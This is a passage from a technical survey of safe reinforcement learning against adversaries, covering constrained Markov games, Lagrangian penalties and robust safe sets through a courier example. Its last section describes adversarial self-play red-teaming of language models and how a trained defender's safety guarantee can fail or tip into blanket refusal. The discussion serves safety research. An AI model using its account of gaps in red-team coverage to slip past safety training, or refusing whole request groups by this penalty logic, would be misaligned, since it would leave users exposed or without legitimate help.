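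Germano and colleagues' algorithm guarantees this share without being told which policy is safe or how much slack there is. The share can be small. With ten steps and a slack of 1, it is 1/11, and regret against the full hindsight reward may still grow in proportion to T. The algorithm also has to see the full reward and cost tables after each episode. *Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement.

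Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, raise the share to ξ/(1 + ξ) and measure it against the best reward without any constraint. This guarantee requires a policy with slack ξ at every state-action pair it might visit, which is a stronger condition. Their bound on violation holds without any slack.

Other researchers keep the full reward as the target but compare the agent with a more cautious policy. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, require the comparison policy to stay within budget in every episode, not just on average. Regret and strong violation both grow as √T, and the agent needs neither a known safe policy nor any slack. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, achieve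 the same rates for linear CMDPs with adversarial rewards and costs, and their computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. In both papers the agent sees the full cost function after each episode, so a courier who took the slow road would also have to learn what the fast road would have cost.

Low regret guarantees much less under the weaker comparison. When traffic is busy for the first half and quiet for the second, the comparison policy can drive fast only half the time, even in the quiet half, because it would otherwise exceed the budget on each busy day. A courier who matches its earnings of 6.5 a day has no regret by this measure, but earns 3.5 a day less than the best policy that meets the budget on average.

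In *Cautious regret minimization*, Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) proposed a compromise for online convex optimisation that requires the comparison policy to meet the budget over every window of K rounds. If busy and quiet days alternate, a two-day window lets the comparison policy drive fast every day, but if traffic changes only once, halfway through, short windows don't allow this.

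A guarantee can also depend on how much the environment changes. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues add up the distance between each episode's expected rewards and the closest fixed table, do the same for costs, and call the larger total C. Their bounds on regret and strong violation are both of order √T + C. If the courier's traffic is quiet except on √T scattered days, C is at most √T and the bounds remain of order √T. If traffic changes halfway through, C is T/2 and the bounds grow linearly with T, which makes them uninformative, as the impossibility result requires.

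The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Result | Adversarial | Assumption or weaker target | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Bae and Lee | Rewards | Some policy has slack | T^¾ | T^¾ |
| Zuo and Stradi | Rewards | Known safe policy | √T/ξ + 1/(ξ₀ξ) | None in any episode |
| Germano and colleagues | Rewards and costs | Slack in every episode, share ξ/(L + ξ) of best reward | √T | √T |
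| Stradi and colleagues, 2025 | Rewards and costs | Slack at every step, share ξ/(1 + ξ) of best reward | √T | √T |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | Rewards and costs | Total change C | √T + C | √T + C, strong |
| Zhu and colleagues | Costs | Comparison policy safe in every episode | √T | √T, strong |
| Yu, Wei and Lee | Rewards and costs | Comparison policy safe in every episode | √T | √T, strong |

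### Why the multiplier lags behind

The standard multiplier λ is a running total of past excess cost, so it reflects how busy the fast road was on earlier trips, not how busy it will be tomorrow. After a long quiet spell λ is zero, and if its steps are small, the courier can exceed the budget on hundreds of busy days before λ reaches 7.

An opponent who knows the update rule can do more damage. Suppose the courier takes the fast road when λ is below 7 and the slow road when it is above, and the opponent makes traffic busy only on days when the courier is about to take the fast road. After the initial rise, λ hovers around 7 and the courier alternates between the roads, earning 6.5 a day at an average cost of 0.5. Taking the fast road every day would have earned 10 at the same average cost, because half of the days were quiet. Violation stays small while regret grows by 3.5 a day. The courier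 doesn't notice, because it never uses the fast road on a quiet day. A different step size wouldn't help, since the opponent only has to follow λ. Calibrated forecasts would have secured 8.25, partly because the forecaster randomises, so the opponent can't predict the courier's choice.

Mannor and colleagues tried a faster multiplier, which doubles whenever average cost is over budget and halves otherwise. It can go from 0.001 to 1,000 in 20 steps. They tested it on a controller that decides when to put a computer's processor to sleep, but they present it as a heuristic without the guarantees of calibrated play.

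Germano and colleagues keep small multiplier steps, of order 1/√T, but require the policy updates to have low regret over every interval of episodes, not only in total. A learner with low total regret can still respond badly during one stretch of high costs, in which the multiplier may grow very large. They prove that their policy and multiplier updates both have this property, and that this keeps the multiplier bounded.

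In the algorithm of Yu, Wei and Lee, the multiplier grows exponentially with accumulated excess cost, and a correction term subtracted in every episode keeps it stable. Earlier proofs relied on slack in the constraints to bring the multiplier back down. The earlier algorithms also mixed some random behaviour into the policy so that the probability of an action it might need again never came close to zero. In linear CMDPs, this mixing kept the rate from improving on T^¾.

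Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues correct the lag in the cost estimates instead of using a multiplier. An ordinary average over N visits to a state-action pair gives the latest cost a weight of 1/N. Their estimate gives it a weight of (1 + Γ)/N, where Γ is zero until the accumulated violation exceeds what chance would explain, and then grows with the violation. After 100 visits, Γ = 9 raises the weight of the latest cost from 1% to 10%, so the estimate follows a change in traffic much sooner.

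## Which methods have been built for constrained play against an opponent?

Training with a learned multiplier can settle on a policy that looks safe only because the opponent was trying to lower the agent's reward rather than cause violations. Researchers have tried to avoid this by penalizing the agent only for violations, by dropping the penalty altogether, or by ruling out dangerous actions before optimizing reward. Others keep the multiplier but let the policy go on changing.

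### Charging only for violations

The Lagrangian pays the agent for staying under budget as well as charging it for going over. A rectified penalty keeps only the charge. Ganguly and colleagues fix λ at a high value and look for the policy that solves

max over π of min over σ of [J_r(π, σ) − λ max(0, J_c(π, σ) − d)].

For a single agent, a large enough λ gives the exact answer. Without an opponent, the courier's objective is 3 + 7p − λ max(0, p − 0.5). For any λ above 7, the objective rises until p = 0.5 and then falls, so the even split is the only best choice.

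With an opponent who can delay traffic or create a hazard, the penalty is only approximate. Suppose the courier takes the fast road with a probability p above 0.5. Delays hold it to 3 + p, and hazards leave it with

3 + 7p − λ(p − 0.5).

A hazard gives the courier 6p more in pay than a delay does, so the opponent prefers hazards only when the penalty exceeds 6p. Just above the budget the penalty is tiny. The opponent therefore keeps delaying traffic, and the courier pays no penalty at all. The courier does best to raise p until both attacks leave it with the same amount, which happens at

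p = 0.5λ / (λ − 6).

If λ is at least 12, the worst-case cost then exceeds the budget by 3/(λ − 6). If λ is smaller, the courier always drives fast.

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of the fast road | Worst-case cost over budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.714 | 0.214 |
| 60 | 0.556 | 0.056 |
| 300 | 0.510 | 0.010 |

No finite weight removes the excess here, but a larger weight lowers its upper bound. Let V be the highest reward that a robustly feasible policy can guarantee. That policy never incurs a penalty, so the best policy under the penalty has a penalised reward of at least V against every opponent. If no policy can get a reward above R, the penalty on this best policy is at most R − V, and its cost exceeds the budget by at most (R − V)/λ. For the courier at λ = 60, this bound is 6.5/60, or about 0.108, roughly twice the true excess.

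Ganguly and colleagues say that the rectified penalty separates the reward problem from the constraint problem, but in their formula one opponent still chooses both terms. If the penalty instead used the highest cost that any opponent could cause, the courier's objective would be 3 + p − λ max(0, p − 0.5), and the penalty would be exact for any λ above 1. The agent would also have to train against a second opponent that only tries to raise cost.

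### Learning the environment at the same time

RHC-UCRL, the algorithm of Ganguly and colleagues, also has to learn how the environment responds to both players. It fits a model that predicts the next state and gives a margin of error for each prediction. It chooses the agent's policy by assuming the most favourable outcomes within those margins, which the paper calls hallucination, and the opponent's policy by assuming the least favourable ones. The two policies then play an episode, and the new data narrow the margins.

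For a fixed episode length H, regret and total constraint violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes T, provided the environment is not too hard to learn. The bounds contain a factor C^H, where C is a constant above 1 that depends on how sharply the next state and the policies respond to small changes. If C is 2, this factor is about 1,000 for episodes of 10 steps and about 10³⁰ for episodes of 100 steps. The bound for the unconstrained algorithm that RHC-UCRL extends also grows exponentially with H.

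The violation bound covers strong violation, but it measures each policy's cost against the opponent policy that the algorithm played in that episode, which may not be the most dangerous one. With λ = 10, the courier's opponent delays traffic every day and the courier always drives fast. The recorded violation is zero, but if the opponent chose hazards instead, the cost would be twice the permitted amount. The theorem sets λ to T^κ for some κ below 1/2, so the weight is larger in longer runs, but the courier's worst-case excess would still add up to about 3T^(1−κ), which grows faster than √T.

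Ganguly and colleagues tested RHC-UCRL on two standard control tasks with an adversary that disturbs the motion. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and its cost is the cart's distance from the centre. RHC-UCRL came close to the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its cost below the limit of 30. The unconstrained algorithm earned slightly less, and its cost stayed above the limit from about episode 1,000. In Pendulum, the unconstrained algorithm earned more reward but remained unsafe.

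The penalty weights in these tests, 30 and 50, were chosen by hand. A designer no longer has to find the one right value, but still has to know how large the weight must be. With returns of up to 500, a weight of 30 guarantees only that the excess over the limit is at most about 17, which is more than half of the CartPole limit.

### Switching between reward and safety

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), avoids choosing a weight. The opponent is an environment with a range of possible transition probabilities. Before every update, RRPO estimates the worst case for reward and for each cost separately. If a worst-case cost is over budget by more than a tolerance δ, the update is used only to reduce that cost; otherwise, it is used to improve reward. RRPO also keeps the best policy found so far that was within the tolerance.

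For the courier, suppose each update multiplies or divides the odds of taking the fast road by about 1.1, and δ is 0.02. Starting from p = 0.9, the courier needs 22 updates to bring its worst-case cost within the tolerance, which leaves p at 0.499. The next update raises p to 0.524, the one after that lowers it again, and the algorithm keeps 0.499. The courier can then guarantee a reward of 3.499, almost the best possible. (This assumes that RRPO goes on improving reward after a policy passes every check. The published pseudocode changes only the reward target at that point, so a literal implementation would get stuck.)

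RRPO never merges the two opponents, and it has no dual problem, so a duality gap doesn't affect it. But its guarantee weakens as the possible environments differ more. After T updates, the reward shortfall and the excess cost are both at most of order 1/√T + c, where c is the largest total variation distance between any two environments in the range. This distance is the most that the probability of any set of next states can differ between them. If the chance of slipping on a floor lies between 0 and 5%, c is 0.05. If an opponent can decide whether the road is clear or hazardous, c is 1, its highest possible value, and the guarantee is of no use.

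The first version of the paper omitted c, and a later version corrected the theorem after comments in public peer review. The paper compares RRPO with a 2025 method by Kitamura and colleagues that has no such residual error but needs a binary search and about 1/ε⁴ updates instead of 1/ε².

In a gridworld with a short route past obstacles and a longer, safer one, RRPO learned the longer route, while the non-robust method it builds on took the short one. In Mountain Car, where a car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, RRPO broke the limit much less often when gravity was 20% stronger. The most relevant comparison used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a limit on energy use. RRPO earned more reward within the limit than a robust primal-dual method. A robust method with no constraint scored highest but exceeded the limit. The first two tests used slippery floors and stronger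 gravity as disturbances, which don't adapt to the agent as a hostile player would.

### Securing safety first

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains agents against two opponents, one attacking reward and the other safety. Its constraint requires a function h(s) to stay at or above zero at every step, whatever the opponent does. The paper predates the work of Ganguly and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first to study safety constraints against an explicit adversary.

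Some states are safe for now but already lost. Suppose the fast road leads to a junction where a rival can force a collision, whatever the courier does. Let h be −1 in a collision and 1 everywhere else. The junction has h = 1, but a courier who cares about safety should never go there. The safety value of a state captures this. It is the lowest h that will ever occur from that state onwards if the agent tries to keep h high and the opponent tries to push it down:

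W(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of min over b of W(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows actions a and b. The junction has a safety value of −1. The depot has a safety value of 1, because the courier can take the slow road.

The states with W ≥ 0 form the robust invariant set, from which the agent can stay safe forever. An action is safe if no response by the opponent can take the agent out of this set. Once the agent is restricted to safe actions, the opponent can lower the agent's reward but cannot make it unsafe. The remaining problem is an ordinary zero-sum Markov game in which the agent has fewer actions in some states, so Shapley's state-by-state method works again, with no budget to share between states and no multiplier to find.

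The algorithm, dual policy iteration, improves two policies in turn. The safety policy picks the action with the highest safety value against the worst response. The task policy maximises guaranteed reward, using only actions after which the current safety policy could still keep the agent safe. It may randomise among these actions, and a small linear program finds the best mixture for each state. In states outside the safe set, the task policy copies the safety policy to limit the damage. Li and colleagues prove that the safe set never shrinks and that both policies converge to the best ones.

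The proof assumes finitely many states and deterministic transitions. It also uses a discounted safety value, because repeated updates of the original formula may not converge:

W(s) = (1 − γ_h) h(s) + γ_h min{ h(s), max over a of min over b of W(s′) }.

Discounting can make a state look safe when an unavoidable collision is far away. On a one-way road with an unavoidable collision k steps ahead, W = 1 − 2γ_h^k. With γ_h = 0.9, W is positive when the collision is seven or more steps away, so the algorithm would treat the entrance to a long road as safe. With γ_h = 0.99, W is positive only when the collision is at least 69 steps away. Li and colleagues assume that γ_h is close enough to 1 for the effect of discounting not to matter.

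### A neural-network version

For continuous states, Li and colleagues developed the dually robust actor-critic (DRAC), which brings the multiplier back. A network supplies a multiplier λ(s) for each state, and the task policy maximises

(reward value against the reward opponent) + λ(s) × (safety value against the safety opponent).

Each term has its own opponent, which avoids the error of the scalarised game. But the convergence proof does not cover this version, and the multiplier network could have the training problems that Zhang and colleagues found in the single-agent case.

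Li and colleagues tested DRAC on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker, with five runs each. They tested each agent without an opponent, against an opponent trained to cause violations, and against one trained to reduce reward. Only DRAC and a variant trained without the reward-reducing opponent stayed safe in all three conditions, and DRAC earned considerably more reward than the variant.

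The single-agent Lagrangian method stayed safe when nothing disturbed it but not under attack, which is direct evidence that a multiplier learned without an opponent can fail against one. Because the agent had not trained against either kind of opponent, the result doesn't show how a multiplier would perform if the agent trained against both from the start.

The test opponents were the ones DRAC had trained against. A harder test would freeze the finished policy and train a new attacker to exploit it. The opponents were also weaker than the agent. On the cart, they could push with at most half the agent's force.

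### Learning which actions are safe

Dual policy iteration requires knowing where each pair of actions leads. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023), the agent learns this during play, and transitions can be random. Most of the paper concerns a single agent, but an appendix extends the method to zero-sum Markov games.

The method works backwards from the end of an episode. A state is potentially unsafe if, for every action of the agent, the opponent has a response with a nonzero chance of leading to an unsafe state. An action is safe if every response has no chance of leading to a potentially unsafe state. The algorithm gives every unsafe action a value of minus infinity and then solves the table of payoffs for each state.

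The agent starts by assuming that every state and action is safe. It corrects this only as it measures costs and sees where actions lead. Over T steps in total, and ignoring logarithms, violations add up to at most about

√(ST) + S²ABH²,

where S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions of the two players, and H is the length of an episode. The first term comes from errors in estimating costs. The second comes from surprises, in which a pair of actions leads somewhere the agent has never seen it lead. There can be at most S²ABH of these, and each can spoil at most one episode of H steps.

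This bounds the number of surprises but not their timing. A rival could delay traffic for 1,000 days and then create its first hazard, and until that day the courier would have good reason to think the fast road was safe. Xiong and colleagues did not include an opponent in their experiments. They also don't claim that the agent is safe during learning, since an agent that starts with no knowledge of the dangers can't avoid them all.

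### What a strict rule costs

A courier that must never risk a near miss earns only 3 a day, but it could guarantee 3.5 if its expected cost were allowed to reach 0.5.

Safe action sets can handle a budget if the limit applies to the actual total rather than the expected total. Suppose the courier has ten deliveries to make and may have at most five near misses. If the state includes the number of near misses still allowed, the fast road is a safe action whenever that number is at least one. The courier takes the fast road until it has had five near misses and a slower one after that.

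The total number of near misses can never exceed five. An opponent who only delays traffic holds the courier to 4 a day, or 40 in all. Hazards give the courier more, because each of the five adds 6 to its pay and each slow day that may follow takes away only 1. The courier can therefore guarantee 40. Tossing a coin every day guarantees only 35 and limits near misses to five only on average.

### Lagrangian games

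Another group of methods keeps the multipliers but doesn't look for a single fixed policy. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, Das and colleagues (2025) have the players repeatedly solve a Lagrangian game, which is the unconstrained game at the current multipliers. After each solve, the players simulate the solution for a fixed number of steps and update the multipliers from the measured costs, which creates the next game. The resulting sequence of policies forms a non-stationary Nash equilibrium, in which the players' rules change over time. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* extends the approach to players who each have their own limits and multipliers, even when those limits depend on what the others do.

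Changing policies over time can close a duality gap that a fixed pair of policies can't. The two cooperating players from the earlier example had to keep their expected cost at or below 0.5. Choosing independently, they could earn at most 3.09, while the dual value was 3.5. If they solve each Lagrangian game for their joint benefit, they both pick action 2 when λ is just below 1 and both pick action 1 when it is just above. The multiplier then moves back and forth across 1, much as it did for the single courier. On average they earn 3.5 at a cost of 0.5, because the multiplier coordinates their choices as a shared coin flip would.

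However, solving each Lagrangian game may be hard. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022) note in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* that Nash equilibria exist in constrained Markov games but are PPAD-complete to compute, so nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. They instead propose a correlated equilibrium, in which the players coordinate their random choices, and show that it takes polynomial time to compute.

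Zero-sum games are easier, but adding a penalty can make a game no longer zero-sum. If a penalty for near misses is subtracted from the courier's reward without being added to the rival's, their interests are no longer exactly opposed. Adding it to the rival's reward keeps the game zero-sum, but the result is the scalarised game, with its single merged opponent.

The equilibrium also protects each player only as long as the others stick to it. Suppose the rival wants only to minimise the courier's pay, and is indifferent to the penalty. At λ = 0 the courier always drives fast and the rival always delays traffic. The courier's cost is zero, so the pair of strategies is feasible, and neither player gains by switching. But if the rival creates hazards instead, even though this is worse for the rival, the courier's cost rises to twice the limit.

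Updating the multiplier doesn't help, because the measured cost is zero while the rival only delays traffic, so λ stays at 0. Even a higher λ would leave fast driving and delays as an equilibrium, because the penalty applies only to near misses, which delays don't cause. Lagrangian games suit drivers or companies that pursue known interests and respect their own limits, but they do not protect against a malicious player or one whose goals the designer has misjudged.

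### Language models trained against an attacker

Language models face opponents who write prompts meant to draw out harmful responses. In Self-RedTeam, from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model alternates between writing such prompts as the attacker and answering them as the defender, and a separate reward model judges the result. *MAGIC* (2026) trains a separate attacker, which rewrites requests, alongside the defender. Both methods keep producing new attacks as the defender improves, rather than training it only on a fixed list.

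These games include safety in the payoff and use no budget or multiplier. The argument for safety relies on the definition of an equilibrium, in which the attacker can't gain by switching to any other prompt. If the attacker's best prompt fails to produce a harmful response, then no prompt produces one. Several of the conditions for this guarantee are hard to check.

Training has to reach an equilibrium, and self-play may not. Even in the courier's two-variable problem, simultaneous gradient steps spiralled away from the solution. The attacker must also have considered every possible prompt. A trained attacker explores only some of them, so when it stops finding successful attacks, the cause may be its own limited skill rather than the defender's strength. Attackers outside the laboratory may have better tools, make more attempts, or use kinds of input that the game left out. The reward model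 must also be right. If it fails to recognise some type of harm, neither player is rewarded for finding it, and the equilibrium is safe only by the reward model's standard.

The argument also assumes that the defender can always give a safe answer without giving anything up. Refusing every request would be safe but useless, so developers also have to reward helpful answers. Harm then becomes a penalty weighed against that reward. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless request is worth 1, a harmful answer loses 50, and a refusal is worth 0. If 1% of a group of indistinguishable requests come from attackers, answering is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 on average, so the defender answers all of them. If 3% do, answering is worth 0.97 − 1.50 = −0.53, and the defender refuses all of them.

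The payoff sets no limit on harmful answers, just as the hand-set penalties of 6 and 8 set no limit on the courier's near misses. Safe RLHF does set such a limit, but it applies to the average cost over the training prompts and may not hold once attackers choose the prompts.
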